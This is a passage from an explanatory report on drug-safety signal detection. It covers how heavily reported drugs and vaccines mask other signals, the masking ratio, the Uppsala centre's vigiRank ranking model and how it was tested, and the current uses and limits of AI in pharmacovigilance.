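Experts can find a signal despite a weak score if the cases are good enough. At the end of 2024, VigiBase held 31 reports of photosensitivity (an abnormal skin reaction to light) with the asthma drug montelukast, fewer than the 37 expected. Fusaroli and colleagues found no excess in any subgroup they tried, and no specific event that was masking one.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre had nevertheless identified the pair as a signal in 2009, when it had only 16 cases. The cases came from eight countries, so a local scare or a single zealous reporter is an unlikely explanation. In 15 of them, the reporter suspected only montelukast. Four patients recovered after stopping the drug, and the reaction returned in two of them when they took it again.

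The statistic gave each of these reports the same weight as a report with half its fields empty. A reviewer can see that two patients whose symptoms went away when they stopped the drug and came back when they restarted it are stronger evidence than a long list of reports with few details. The 16 cases justified an investigation but do not prove that montelukast causes the reaction. Fusaroli and colleagues conclude that no one should dismiss a signal solely because disproportionality is absent.

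### Where safety warnings come from

Case reports contribute to most warnings, but far from all. According to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on them. These were withdrawals, contraindications and boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US label. *Characterization of the safety notes of pharmaceutical products* breaks down notices from the authorities in Peru and Chile in more detail.

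| Evidence behind the notice | Peru (99 notices) | Chile (53 notices) |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports alone | 40 | 21 |
| Case reports and observational studies | 33 | 17 |
| Case reports and clinical trials | 7 | 10 |
| No case reports | 19 | 5 |

In the bottom row, Peru's notices relied mostly on clinical trials, and Chile's on pooled trials and laboratory or animal studies. These figures don't show how many warnings began with a flag, because a single careful case description also counts as a case report.

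Trials are best at detecting the harms that case reports are most likely to miss. Randomisation gives both groups the same background risk, and staff record every event whether or not anyone suspects the drug. Pooled trials led to the US warning that antidepressants may increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Depression itself can cause both, so a doctor who sees one suicidal patient can hardly tell whether the drug contributed.

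Pooled trials also led to the boxed warning about heart attacks with rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, but this harm was visible in the case reports too. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way* found a significant association between the drug and heart attacks in US data for nearly every period since its approval in 1999. A screen can thus flag a real harm years before anyone finds the evidence strong enough to act on.

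According to *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, a signal is more likely to change a European label if several kinds of evidence support it, the event is serious, the mechanism is plausible, or the drug is no more than five years old. Labels are therefore more likely to include harms that more than one method can detect. A test that uses label changes as its standard, like the one by Alvarez and colleagues, probably makes the screening look better than it is.

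### How much a missing flag proves

A missing flag is weak evidence that a pair is harmless. In the test by Khouri and colleagues on VigiBase, the ordinary screen left 276 pairs unflagged, and 59 of them (21%) were real reactions. At the sensitivity and specificity found in that test, a pair with a 10% chance of being real before the screen would still have about a 4% chance if it wasn't flagged. The screen is much less sensitive to harms such as a heart attack in an elderly patient or a cancer that appears years after treatment. A missing flag hardly changes the odds for these harms, so they are where an agency that treats unflagged pairs as safe will be wrong most often.

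Agencies can estimate what their screening misses by repeating the study by Alvarez and colleagues on recent label changes. The result would have the same weaknesses as other tests based on labels. For instance, finasteride would count as a miss even if it does not cause breast cancer in men. Harpaz and colleagues also note that the FDA does not document how its panels weigh the evidence for a label change, so outsiders can't easily tell which changes began without case reports.

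Comparing the results of two separate methods can give a rough estimate of how many reactions both have missed. Suppose a report screen finds 60 real reactions, a search of health records finds 40, and 20 are on both lists. The report screen has found half of the reactions on the other list. If it finds half of all reactions, there are 120 in total, and since the two methods together found 80, both have missed 40. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate assumes that the methods are independent, but both find striking, severe reactions more easily, so the true number of misses is likely to be higher.

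Reviewers could also read a random sample of unflagged pairs. Suppose one in 200 is an unknown reaction that they would recognise from the cases. They would find about three in a sample of 600, and reading that many would use up half of the detailed reviews that EMA's team does in a year. Finding three would fit a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 1.5%, a range too wide to help set a threshold.

An overall rate would also hide the differences between kinds of harm. Coste et al. (2022), in *Methods for drug safety signal detection*, found that only 9.9% of studies of detection methods reported results separately by type of drug exposure or outcome, and that the lack of an agreed reference set makes the studies hard to compare. An agency that wants to know how many cancers or heart attacks it is missing would mostly have to measure that itself, and could not do so from case reports alone.

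## How can heavily reported drugs hide other signals?

Masking happens when many reports of the same event with other drugs raise the expected count for a drug–event pair, so that a real excess of reports no longer stands out. Evans and colleagues described the effect in their 2001 paper on the PRR. Masking is easier to study than the other causes of missed signals because the evidence for it is in the database.

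### How 4,000 reports can hide eight

Suppose a database holds 1,000,000 reports, of which 5,000 name a certain event. A drug has 2,000 reports, and 8 of them name the event. The expected count is 2,000 × 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10, slightly more than the 8 observed. The drug's IC for the event is therefore −0.30, which would give reviewers no reason to investigate.

Now suppose that 4,000 of the 5,000 event reports mention one other drug, which is well known to cause the event. Removing those reports leaves 996,000 in the database, of which 1,000 mention the event. The expected count falls to 2,000 × 1,000 ÷ 996,000 = 2.0. The 8 reports are four times the expected number, so the IC rises to 1.76 and its lower limit to 0.59 (0.55 by the shortcut formula), which is high enough to flag the pair.

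Both calculations are correct, but the original score compares the drug with a mixture in which the heavily reported drug accounts for most of the event reports. The new score compares it with ordinary drugs, which is closer to what a reviewer wants to know, because a drug can cause a reaction even if another drug causes it more often.

Reports on a drug can also hide other signals for the same drug. Suppose a drug has 2,000 reports and 30 of them name a particular event, when 10 would be expected. If a lawsuit then adds 8,000 reports of some other event, the drug's total rises to 10,000 and the expected count to about 50, so the 30 reports look like a shortfall. Fusaroli and colleagues think something similar is possible with montelukast, the asthma drug that has no excess of photosensitivity reports. Many of its reports concern well-publicised psychiatric effects, and together these reports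 may hide other events in a way that is hard to trace.

### The masking ratio

Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *A conceptual approach to the masking effect of measures of disproportionality*, proposed a way to measure the effect. Their *masking ratio* is the score a pair gets without the masking drug, divided by the score it gets with that drug in the database. A ratio of 2 means that the pair's score would double if an analyst removed the masking drug. For the observed-to-expected ratio, the formula is

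masking ratio = (1 − the masking drug's share of all reports) ÷ (1 − its share of the event's reports).

In the example, the notorious drug accounts for 0.4% of all reports and 80% of the event's reports, so the ratio is 0.996 ÷ 0.2 = 4.98. For a drug with a negligible share of the database, the ratio is 1.11 if it accounts for 10% of the event's reports, 2 if it accounts for half, and 5 if it accounts for 80%. The effect is mild over a wide range of shares, then rises steeply.

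A drug can mask an event only if its share of the event's reports is larger than its share of the database, so a masking drug has an excess of the event itself. If its share of the event's reports is smaller, the masking ratio falls below 1 and the drug raises other drugs' scores for that event. This background dilution can produce false alarms.

The formula does not depend on the drug whose score is too low. As long as few reports name both drugs, removing the masking drug multiplies the scores of all other drugs for that event by the same factor. Their order stays the same, so the effect is similar to lowering the threshold for that event. Unmasking can therefore reveal false alarms as well as real reactions.

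Most flagging rules use the lower limit of an interval. The masking ratio is somewhat smaller for that limit than for the PRR itself, because removing reports widens the interval. Maignen, Hauben and Dogné (2017) calculated the difference in *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect*. If an event has 20 reports, 15 on the masking drug and 3 on the drug under study, removing the masking drug's reports multiplies the PRR by 8.5 but its lower limit by only 4.8. The two ratios are usually close for events with more than about 100 reports.

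### Venlafaxine and the statins

The FDA approved the antidepressant venlafaxine in 1993. At the end of 2024, VigiBase held 274 reports of rhabdomyolysis, or severe muscle breakdown, in patients taking the drug, compared with an expected 71. The excess did not become visible until 2010.

Fusaroli and colleagues attribute the hidden venlafaxine signal to statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs that are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis and still account for 43% of all reports of it. When the team removed the reports that linked a statin with rhabdomyolysis, the excess of reports for venlafaxine appeared as early as 2003.

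| Venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis | Observed | Expected | Lower limit of the IC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, all reports | 15 | 23 | about −1.5 |
| 2003, without the statin reports | 14 | 6 | about 0.3 |
| End of 2024, all reports | 274 | 71 | 1.7 |
| End of 2024, without the statin reports | 255 | 36 | 2.6 |

The lower limits for 2003 are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded counts. Unmasking removed only one of the pair's 15 reports that year, but it cut the expected count by about three quarters. The statins must therefore have accounted for roughly three quarters of all rhabdomyolysis reports at the time.

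Their share later fell. Fusaroli and colleagues suggest that people came to expect the reaction and so reported it less often, and that publicity faded after cerivastatin, the statin most notorious for this harm, left the market in 2001.

The flag came about seven years late, but an earlier flag might not have led to an earlier warning. A reviewer who opened the 14 cases in 2003 might have wanted to see more of them. Other causes are also possible. People who take an overdose of an antidepressant and lie unconscious for hours can develop rhabdomyolysis from the pressure on their muscles. The unmasked score only makes it more likely that someone reads the cases and works out the cause.

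A reviewer in 2003 could also have easily identified statins as the mask, since they were an obvious suspect for anyone who looked at rhabdomyolysis. The delay arose because nobody looks at a drug-event pair whose score is below the expected level.

### Vaccines both hide and inflate

Vaccines are the clearest example of products that raise some scores and lower others, because people report them in large numbers but for a narrow range of events. In *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection*, Dodd, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018) used EudraVigilance reports on children to calculate the reporting odds ratio for a reference set of pediatric drug–event pairs, with and without the vaccine reports.

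Removing the vaccine reports raised scores for known drug reactions that are also common after vaccination. But most scores fell, for both real and false drug-event pairs, especially among infants. Vaccine reports had therefore been inflating the scores for most drugs and events through background dilution. Dodd and colleagues advise analysts to analyze age groups separately and to remove vaccines only when people typically report the suspected reaction after vaccination.

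The COVID-19 vaccines produced the same effects on a larger scale. By 8 February 2022, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, had received 549,357 spontaneous reports on vaccines, 81% of them on COVID-19 vaccines. Its routine screen compares vaccines only with other vaccines, so these reports dominated the comparison group. In an internal MHRA paper, *Impact of COVID-19 vaccine reports on disproportionality analyses for other vaccines*, Seabroke (2022) examined 22,808 pairs involving the other vaccines.

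With the COVID-19 reports included, 436 pairs passed the agency's threshold, and 399 passed without them. Only 339 passed both times, so including the reports hid 60 flags and created 97 others.

The hidden flags included delayed or missing periods, vaginal bleeding and low blood oxygen. Many people had reported menstrual changes after a COVID-19 vaccine, which raised the expected count for every other vaccine. The extra flags included miscarriage and other pregnancy outcomes. Pregnant women often receive influenza and whooping cough vaccines, whereas COVID-19 vaccines went to all adults, so pregnancy outcomes made up a smaller share of their reports.

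The masking ratio explains both results. The COVID-19 vaccines account for 81% of all reports in the database, so removing them raises the other vaccines' scores for an event only if they account for more than 81% of that event's reports. If their share is 95%, removing them multiplies the other scores by about 3.7, whereas at 40% it cuts those scores to less than a third.

Seabroke judged the overall effect to be small, which fits the figures at the agency's usual threshold. The effect was larger for weaker associations. With the COVID-19 reports included, 1,938 pairs had an EBGM above 1.5, compared with 2,766 without those reports. An organisation with a looser threshold would have lost more flags than the MHRA did.

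### When a product hides its own reactions

Seabroke found a more serious problem, which is that heavy reporting limited the COVID-19 vaccines' own scores. A product's observed-to-expected ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by its share of the database. AstraZeneca's vaccine had 44.6% of the reports in the vaccine-only data, so its ratio could not exceed 2.24. The MHRA's threshold required an EBGM of at least 2.5, so it was practically impossible to flag this vaccine for anything in that data.

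One of the affected pairs was thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal combination of blood clots and low platelets. All 17 reports of it named the vaccine, which put the pair at the ceiling of 2.24. Shrinkage then lowered the EBGM to 1.83. The PRR, which excludes the vaccine's own reports from the comparison, was 43.5. Doctors and regulators had already recognised the reaction in 2021, so the low score in 2022 did not delay its discovery.

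Seabroke recommended the PRR for the two dominant vaccines. This removes the ceiling, but two dominant products can still hide a reaction they share. The AstraZeneca and Pfizer vaccines account for 44.6% and 30.1% of the reports. Suppose an event is ten times as common in the reports for each of them as in the reports for other vaccines. Pfizer's PRR for the event would be only about 1.5, because AstraZeneca's reports make up most of Pfizer's comparison group.

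EudraVigilance holds reports on drugs as well as vaccines, so the COVID-19 vaccines never dominated it to the same degree. According to EMA's *2023 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2024), they accounted for 39% of the reports that arrived in 2022 and 11% in 2023. But the old reports remain in the database, so the surge of 2021 and 2022 will affect expected counts for years in any screen that counts everything on file.

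### What large-scale tests found

Two research teams have studied how common masking is by removing masking drugs from the data across many events and counting the new flags.

Wang, Hochberg, Pearson and colleagues (2010), in *An Experimental Investigation of Masking*, scored all drugs for 63 events in FDA reports from 2001 to 2005 and found 8,719 flags. They then removed the reports on drugs that statistical rules picked out as likely to be masking other signals, such as those with the most surprising excess of an event. Depending on the rule, this uncovered 38 to 156 new flags, an increase of 0.4% to 1.8%, but a significant number of the original flags also disappeared.

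Wang and colleagues could check the evidence for only a few of the new flags. None had strong outside evidence of a causal link, though two had some evidence of a possible link. Most either had no outside support or concerned reactions already on the label. Their statistical rules missed much of the masking. When they removed each drug in turn from a small part of the data, they found up to ten times as many new flags. They consider removing every drug in turn impractical except for particular events, and they advise against routinely unmasking a whole database.

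In *Assessing the extent and impact of the masking effect of disproportionality analyses*, Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) tested nearly 50,000 drug-event pairs in EudraVigilance and the drug company Pfizer's database, using events important to public health. About 60% of the pairs in EudraVigilance and 84% in Pfizer's database had a masking ratio above 1. Such a ratio is weak evidence of serious masking, since any drug with a slight excess of an event produces one. Serious masking was rare and mainly affected events with few reports. Removing the strongest masker for each pair uncovered 974 new flags in EudraVigilance, some of which were true signals.

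Their summary gives the share of pairs with serious masking as 0.003%, or one or two pairs out of 50,000, which is hard to reconcile with the 974 new flags. If the figure is a fraction misprinted as a percentage, the share is 0.3%, or about 150 pairs. Serious masking is rare either way, but 150 such pairs would be worth an agency's attention.

| Study | Data | What the researchers removed | Effect on the flags or scores |
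|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | FDA database, 2001–2005, 63 events | Drugs that statistical rules picked as likely maskers | 38 to 156 new flags on top of 8,719, and some lost |
| Maignen and colleagues | EudraVigilance and Pfizer's database, nearly 50,000 pairs | The strongest masking drug | 974 new flags in EudraVigilance |
| Dodd and colleagues | Children's reports in EudraVigilance | All vaccines | Higher scores for events common after vaccination, lower scores for most others |
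| Seabroke | UK vaccine reports to February 2022, 22,808 pairs | All COVID-19 vaccines | 60 flags gained, 97 lost |

The first two studies both found that masking changes few flags in a large and varied database. They are not fully independent, since Manfred Hauben of Pfizer took part in both. They also count flags rather than harms, and a small change in a score can uncover an important harm if the drug-event pair is just below the threshold. One flag that Maignen and colleagues uncovered, for the antibiotic nose and throat spray fusafungine, had a masking ratio of only 1.04. Five years after their analysis, European regulators revoked the spray's licences because of the risk behind that flag.

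Studies can also exaggerate masking by defining it too broadly. *A stratification method based on clustering*, a study of about 1.1 million Chinese records, counts every known reaction that the screen fails to flag as masked. Many known reactions go unflagged for other reasons, such as under-reporting, and removing other drugs' reports would not make the screen flag them.

### One event, 34 unrelated drugs

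The average over thousands of pairs can hide severe masking of a single event. Doctors associate *osteonecrosis*, the death of bone tissue, with steroids and some drugs for weak bones. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* covers the FDA's database and includes 34 drugs that the researchers considered unrelated to the condition.

If the baseline were fair, these 34 drugs would have reporting odds ratios around 1. All were below 1, with a median of 0.16, so a drug would need about six times the reporting level of a typical unrelated drug to reach a ratio of 1.

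The researchers then removed reports on bone-loss treatments and HIV drugs that had been the subject of lawsuits. These reports made up 58% of the osteonecrosis cases, and removing them raised the median from 0.16 to 0.38. Removing the steroid reports as well raised it to 0.44. The masking formula closely predicts the first increase, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.58) and 0.38 ÷ 0.16 are both about 2.4.

Even then, most of the 34 drugs had ratios below 1, because the remaining reports included other drugs with an excess of osteonecrosis. A few drugs with a large excess of an event always pull the others below the average, so a ratio of 0.8 for osteonecrosis should not reassure a reviewer.

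### Removing the masking drug

The most direct remedy is to remove the masking drug's reports and score the event again. That drug is usually easy to find. Maignen and colleagues showed in a conceptual paper that the strongest masker of an event is the drug with the most reports of it, not counting the drug under study.

Analysts have to decide what to do with reports that name both drugs. Deleting them removes some of the pair's own evidence. Venlafaxine lost 19 of its 274 reports this way, which hardly mattered, but a pair with only four reports could lose its flag.

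It is also unclear when to stop removing drugs. After an analyst removes the strongest masker, another drug takes its place, and each round uncovers new flags. In their 2017 paper, Maignen and colleagues warn that someone could repeat the procedure until it produces the result they hoped for. They also expect unmasking to raise the share of false alarms further with each round. They therefore suggest removing only the strongest maskers and judging the exercise by how many of the new flags clinical review confirms.

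Checking every combination also takes a lot of computation, because the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of pairs. With regression, one of the options Fusaroli and colleagues list, analysts don't have to choose maskers by hand. Regression estimates each drug's link with an event while adjusting for the other drugs in the model, but it depends on how completely the reports list those drugs.

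### Stratifying and narrowing the comparison

Another option is to divide the database into groups and score each one separately. The MHRA planned to do this by period, with 2021 as its own group because so many COVID-19 vaccine reports arrived that year. Most of those reports would then no longer affect the scores of other vaccines. But each group holds fewer reports, so a pair whose reports are spread over several periods may not reach the minimum in any of them.

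An analyst can also choose a narrower comparison group, such as drugs for the same illness. This removes some maskers but can make others stronger, because a single drug may account for a much larger share of the reports in a small group than in the whole database.

Comparing a drug only with other reports on patients who have the same disease can hide a signal. VigiBase holds 70 reports of anaemia with tisagenlecleucel, a leukaemia treatment made from a patient's own immune cells, against 23 expected. Leukaemia itself causes anaemia, which is a reason to compare the treatment only with other reports on leukaemia patients. When Fusaroli and colleagues did this, the excess disappeared, with 33 reports against 36 expected.

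Comparing within the narrower group did not settle the question. A third of its reports concerned three other leukaemia drugs (13% ibrutinib, 10% imatinib and 10% venetoclax), all of which are themselves associated with anaemia. Fusaroli and colleagues argue that these drugs raised the expected count and could hide a real effect. Among reports that do not mention leukaemia, tisagenlecleucel still had more anaemia reports than expected (37 against 14), but many of those patients probably had leukaemia that nobody recorded.

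The IC rule would flag 33 reports only if the expected count were below about 22. By a rough calculation, removing the three drugs would lower the expected count from 36 to that level only if they supplied about 60% of the group's anaemia reports while making up 33% of all its reports. This much masking is possible, but the published figures do not show it. The leukaemia itself may explain much of the original excess, and reviewers would have to read the cases to find out.

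Comparing drugs of the same class can cause a similar problem. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* compares drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with one another, and methylphenidate accounts for 51.3% of the reports. The researchers repeated the analysis against all children's reports in the FDA database. Methylphenidate still had no strong flags, so its large share of the reports did not explain the lack of flags in the first analysis.

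Narrowing the comparison to one therapeutic group also did worse than the ordinary screen in the test by Khouri and colleagues. It is better suited to specific questions about a drug-event pair that a reviewer is already examining. Fusaroli and colleagues advise analysts to check which drugs and events dominate the narrowed group before trusting its scores.

### Where masking is worth looking for

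In a large database with many kinds of products, masking causes far fewer missed signals than under-reporting or high background rates do. Masking matters more in vaccine-only databases and company databases, where a few products can supply most of the reports. It also matters after a lawsuit, a scare or a mass vaccination campaign, and for rare events that people report mainly with one drug or drug class.

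An agency can look for masking without unmasking everything by calculating, for each event, the share of reports that name the most-reported drug. If that share is 20%, removing the drug can raise other drugs' scores by at most a quarter, so only pairs just below the threshold could gain a flag. At 80%, scores could rise fivefold, and a second analysis is clearly worthwhile. VigiBase had about 2,000 reaction terms in 2005, so the check would need a few thousand calculations instead of billions.

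The check for masking has to cover drug classes as well as single drugs. Several statins shared the rhabdomyolysis reports, so the share of any one statin would have understated their combined effect. The agency could start with its designated medical events, where a missed reaction would do the most harm. EMA's reviewers already read the cases for those events whatever the score, which partly protects against masking.

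Whether the extra flags justify the reviewers' time is still uncertain. In 2017, Maignen and colleagues proposed a test in which reviewers would judge flags without knowing which had appeared only after unmasking. By then, nobody had systematically measured how many of the new flags were real.

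## Can ranking by the quality of reports, or AI, choose better?

Removing a masking drug corrects the expected count, but the observed count still gives every report equal weight, even though the evidence for montelukast lay in a few well-described cases. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre tried to account for the quality of reports in the first screen with *vigiRank*, a model it has used since 2014 to rank drug–event pairs for signal detection.

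### How vigiRank scores a pair

The model uses five facts about a pair. The last column of the table shows a fictional pair with eight reports, which Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017) use to explain the method in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*.

| Predictor | What the model counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informative reports | Reports with nearly all important fields filled in | 3 |
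| Recent reports | Reports entered in the last three years | 3 |
| Disproportionality | Yes or no | Yes |
| Narratives | Reports with a free-text account | 3 |
| Geographic spread | Countries in which the pair's IC is positive | 4 |

A report is informative if its completeness score is at least 0.9. The score starts at 1 for a report that gives the patient's age and sex, the time to onset, the reason for treatment, the dose, the outcome, the country, the type of report and reporter, and a free-text account. Each missing item lowers the score by a fixed factor. An informative report can lack at most one item, which must be the outcome, the free text, or the type of report or reporter.

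The model counts a pair as disproportionate if it passes the ordinary IC rule, or if it shows an excess in a subgroup, such as an age band, under a stricter 99% or 99.9% interval. The subgroup test may help the model detect reactions like hepatitis with ceftriaxone, whose excess appears only in the elderly.

The model then combines the five answers by *logistic regression*, which adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a probability:

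S = −3.45 + the sum of (weight × value) for the five predictors,

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−S)).

In the example, the five contributions add up to 2.00, so S is −1.45 and the probability is 0.19.

Each extra report of the same kind adds less to a pair's score than the one before. Otherwise the pairs with the most reports, which are rarely new, would always rank first. A count adds nothing to the score until it reaches a level that fewer than 20% of false pairs reached. Pairs with few recent reports lose points.

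Caster and colleagues report that the lowest possible score is 0.011, the highest is 0.34, and a pair with disproportionality and nothing else scores 0.023. Converting these scores back to S shows that disproportionality roughly doubles the odds, while a complete lack of recent reports cuts them to about a third. Informative reports, narratives and geographic spread together can multiply the odds nearly eightfold. A pair with no disproportionality could therefore reach about 0.20, far above the 0.023 for a pair with only disproportionality.

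The score is useful for ranking but should not be read as the chance that a pair is real, because the researchers fitted the model to a list with one real signal for every 20 false pairs. If only one pair in 1,000 were real, the same evidence would give the example pair a score of about 0.005 instead of 0.19.

### What the model does not use

The Uppsala researchers also tested three other predictors, which were coded records of *positive dechallenge* (the reaction stopped when the drug was stopped), coded records of *positive rechallenge* (the reaction returned when the drug was restarted), and the reporter's own opinion about the cause. They fitted the model with the lasso, a method that sets a predictor's weight to zero unless it improves the fit enough, and all three were dropped.

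One likely reason is that the database holds only coded entries, which may be wrong, whereas an expert reads the account of the case. Another is that reporters seldom call a link "certain" when nobody yet knows that the drug can cause the event.

The rest measures how much a report contains, regardless of what it supports, so a detailed report counts as informative even if the illness began before the treatment. The researchers had not expected completeness to predict real signals, and suggested that people may write fuller reports when their suspicion is stronger.

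This puts countries where reports usually lack detail at a disadvantage. European reports in VigiBase are more often informative than those from other regions, so a reaction that occurs mainly elsewhere could rank lower for reasons unrelated to the drug. The model also does not correct for the patient's illness or other medicines, so the excess of stroke reports for insulin would still count towards ranking stroke higher as a possible reaction to it.

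### A test on old signals

The researchers first tested vigiRank on historical data. They started from the 532 reactions that Alvarez and colleagues had used and kept the 264 that they could match to VigiBase with reports from at least two countries. They added 5,280 false drug-event pairs, chosen at random from the same group of drugs, leaving out events that were on each drug's label or closely related to those on it. They then reconstructed the database as it stood at the end of 2004, when EMA was not yet aware of 118 of the 264 signals.

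| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Number of reports | 0.707 |
| Lower limit of the IC | 0.736 |
| vigiRank | 0.775 |

vigiRank's improvement over the IC was slightly larger than the IC's own improvement over simply counting reports. To check that the model had not merely memorised the list, the researchers split it into five parts and repeatedly fitted the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The same five predictors came out each time.

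vigiRank found some signals that the IC missed. Slow heartbeat with olanzapine, an antipsychotic, was not reported more often than expected overall, but it was among patients aged 12 to 17 and 18 to 44. Two signals for clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, showed no disproportionate reporting anywhere but ranked high on the other four predictors. However, vigiRank placed the skin reaction erythema multiforme with the HIV drug nelfinavir near the bottom, even though in five cases the reaction had stopped after the patient stopped taking the drug.

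Two features of the test may have made vigiRank look better than it is. The researchers dated each report by when the reaction happened, so a report that arrived in 2008 about an illness in 2004 was treated as if it had been available in 2004. All three methods had this advantage, but late reports that follow a warning may be unusually detailed, which would help vigiRank most. Pairs drawn at random also probably include few of the confounded or publicised pairs that cause the most trouble in practice.

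### A test in daily work

A better test is whether reviewers find more signals when they work from the new list. The Uppsala centre runs a review about every six months. Its staff first decide which pairs to consider. They then spend about two weeks on initial assessments, starting with the highest vigiRank score, and sort the pairs into reactions already on the label, non-signals and pairs worth a closer look. A medical doctor checks each decision to take a pair further. Clinical experts, some from outside the centre, then assess the pairs taken further in depth. At either stage, reviewers can keep a pair under review until more reports arrive. The centre calls a pair a signal only when it decides to send a formal written notice to the members of the WHO programme.

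In May 2014 the staff applied this to serious events with drugs that had first appeared in VigiBase within the previous five years. Each drug-event pair had at most 30 reports, from at least two countries. Caster and colleagues compared the results with those for similar pairs from 2009 to 2013, when a pair went to initial assessment once the lower limit of its IC rose above zero.

| Stage | vigiRank, 2014 | IC, 2009–2013 |
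|---|---|---|
| Initial assessments | 194 | 1,592 |
| In-depth assessments | 18 | 215 |
| Signals | 6 | 19 |
| Yield of initial assessments | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Yield of in-depth assessments | 33% | 9% |

With vigiRank, the centre needed about 32 initial assessments for each signal, down from 84. It also needed three in-depth assessments per signal instead of 11, which matters more for the workload because those take far longer.

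The numbers are small, and six signals out of 194 are compatible with a true yield of about 1% to 7%. The difference between the two periods is barely statistically significant at the usual threshold, and would not have been with five signals instead of six.

The comparison group is a larger weakness, because more than the method changed between the periods. In 2014 the centre introduced a bigger and more varied group of assessors, who worked in shorter and more intense sessions, and some of the doctors who approved in-depth assessments had left. Caster and colleagues reply that such changes mainly affect which pairs go forward, while the gain came from what the experts decided afterwards. That answer is only partly convincing, because a group that passes on fewer but better pairs will also raise the yield at the next stage, and the new group did pass on a smaller share.

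The vigiRank assessors also reviewed only the top pairs on a ranked list, whereas the earlier assessors handled pairs as they crossed a threshold. A list ranked by the IC might also have had a higher yield near the top. Caster and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the gain. A cleaner test would mix the top pairs from both lists without telling the assessors which list each came from.

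The test also measured only yield. The assessors stopped at a score of 0.061, so the study can't show how many real signals scored lower. The scores don't work as probabilities in practice. If they did, the 194 pairs would have contained at least 12 signals. Part of the shortfall could be reactions already on the label, which are real but no longer new.

Caster and colleagues described the result as a first success that needed independent verification. Two later uses are relevant to the question but don't answer it. In one, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre applied a version of vigiRank to interactions between drugs and found potential signals, none of which involved a newly marketed drug. Many reports contained too little information, and duplicates remained.

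The Dutch drug-safety centre, Lareb, also ranks pairs with a predictive model, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). Lareb's model uses different evidence from vigiRank's, including a standard questionnaire about causality and the share of reports that come from health professionals and from companies. Its use suggests that other centres find the idea practical, but it does not test vigiRank's own predictors.

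### AI for duplicates and coding

The CIOMS report comes from a group of regulators, company scientists and academics that first met in 2022. It counts disproportionality screening as a simple, rule-based form of AI, so by its definition the field has used AI since the late 1990s. Newer systems help at nearly every step between an incoming report and an expert's decision.

Duplicate detection is among the oldest. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses vigiMatch, which compares two records field by field, adding points where they agree and subtracting points where they differ. If the total passes a threshold, the pair becomes a suspected duplicate. The centre sets the threshold by comparing the totals of confirmed duplicates with those of random pairs.

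Agreement on a rare detail should count for much more than agreement on a common one. Two unrelated reports will agree on the patient's sex about half the time, so a match on sex is only weak evidence that the reports are related. A match on the exact date of onset is strong evidence, because unrelated reports seldom share one.

The difficulty is the number of comparisons. VigiBase's 42.4 million records form about 900 trillion possible pairs. A method that compared them all and wrongly matched one unrelated pair in a billion would produce about 900,000 false matches.

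CIOMS reports that machine-learning and probabilistic methods are better than fixed rules at finding duplicate reports, although rules are more common because they are easier to set up. It sees little danger to patients in missing a duplicate within a very large database. This is true for most drug-event pairs, but not for rare ones. Duplicates can also distort vigiRank, because a well-documented case that appears twice counts as two informative reports and two narratives.

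Software also converts a reporter's words into standard codes for drugs and events, and removes patients' names from narratives. These tasks have right answers that a person can check quickly, and CIOMS considers them suitable for automation with little human involvement.

### Reading narratives and judging causes

vigiRank counts narratives but does not read them. A system that could read them might have noticed the five patients who recovered after stopping nelfinavir, even if nobody had coded the fact correctly. Developers have built tools that extract such details, search thousands of narratives by meaning, and group reports that describe similar illnesses. The Swedish Medical Products Agency and some drug companies use automated sorting to decide which incoming reports a person should read first.

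Language models that generate text are at an earlier stage. CIOMS describes early work on using them to summarise case narratives, screen the literature, answer questions about drug labels, write database queries and draft follow-up letters to reporters. It warns that their output varies from one run to the next and that they can produce fluent statements with no basis in the source (*hallucinations*). One safeguard is to have the model answer from retrieved documents, so that its statements are easier to check.

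An average error rate can hide the errors that matter. Among the 16 montelukast cases, two patients' symptoms returned when they took the drug again. Suppose a language model summarises all 16 and omits such a fact 5% of the time. It would have about a 10% chance of omitting at least one of the two. If testers scored every statement in the summaries, the model could still score very well, because most statements concern details such as age and dose. A useful test would measure separately how often the model omits the result of retaking the drug, an earlier illness or a second suspected drug.

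Test data can mislead in the same way as the reference sets for the statistical screen, because they usually contain a much larger share of important reports than the real stream does. CIOMS accepts that developers often have to add examples of rare events to their tests, but asks them to take care that the results hold under real conditions. For signal-detection methods, it prefers tests on historical signals to tests on reactions already on the label.

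Judging causality is the hardest task to hand over to AI. A model works from the report, but the explanation may lie in the patient's other illnesses, the drug's chemistry or a fact that nobody wrote down. Some groups have built models that estimate how likely a drug is to have caused an event in a single case. CIOMS says work on links between drugs and events often needs a person involved, so that the result makes clinical sense.

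Several organisations already use AI routinely, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. For example, CIOMS lists AI-supported literature searches for EudraVigilance and at Lareb in a table that includes each tool's users but not its error rates. It adds that several of EMA's tools are described in public documents but not yet in separate scientific publications. It also cautions that people tend to make overly optimistic claims about technically elegant methods.

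### How much oversight each use needs

CIOMS Working Group XIV avoided detailed technical rules because it expected them to go out of date quickly. Forty-six organisations sent more than 1,000 comments on the draft (Durand, 2025, *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*). CIOMS published the final version on 4 December 2025 (CIOMS, *Working Group XIV*).

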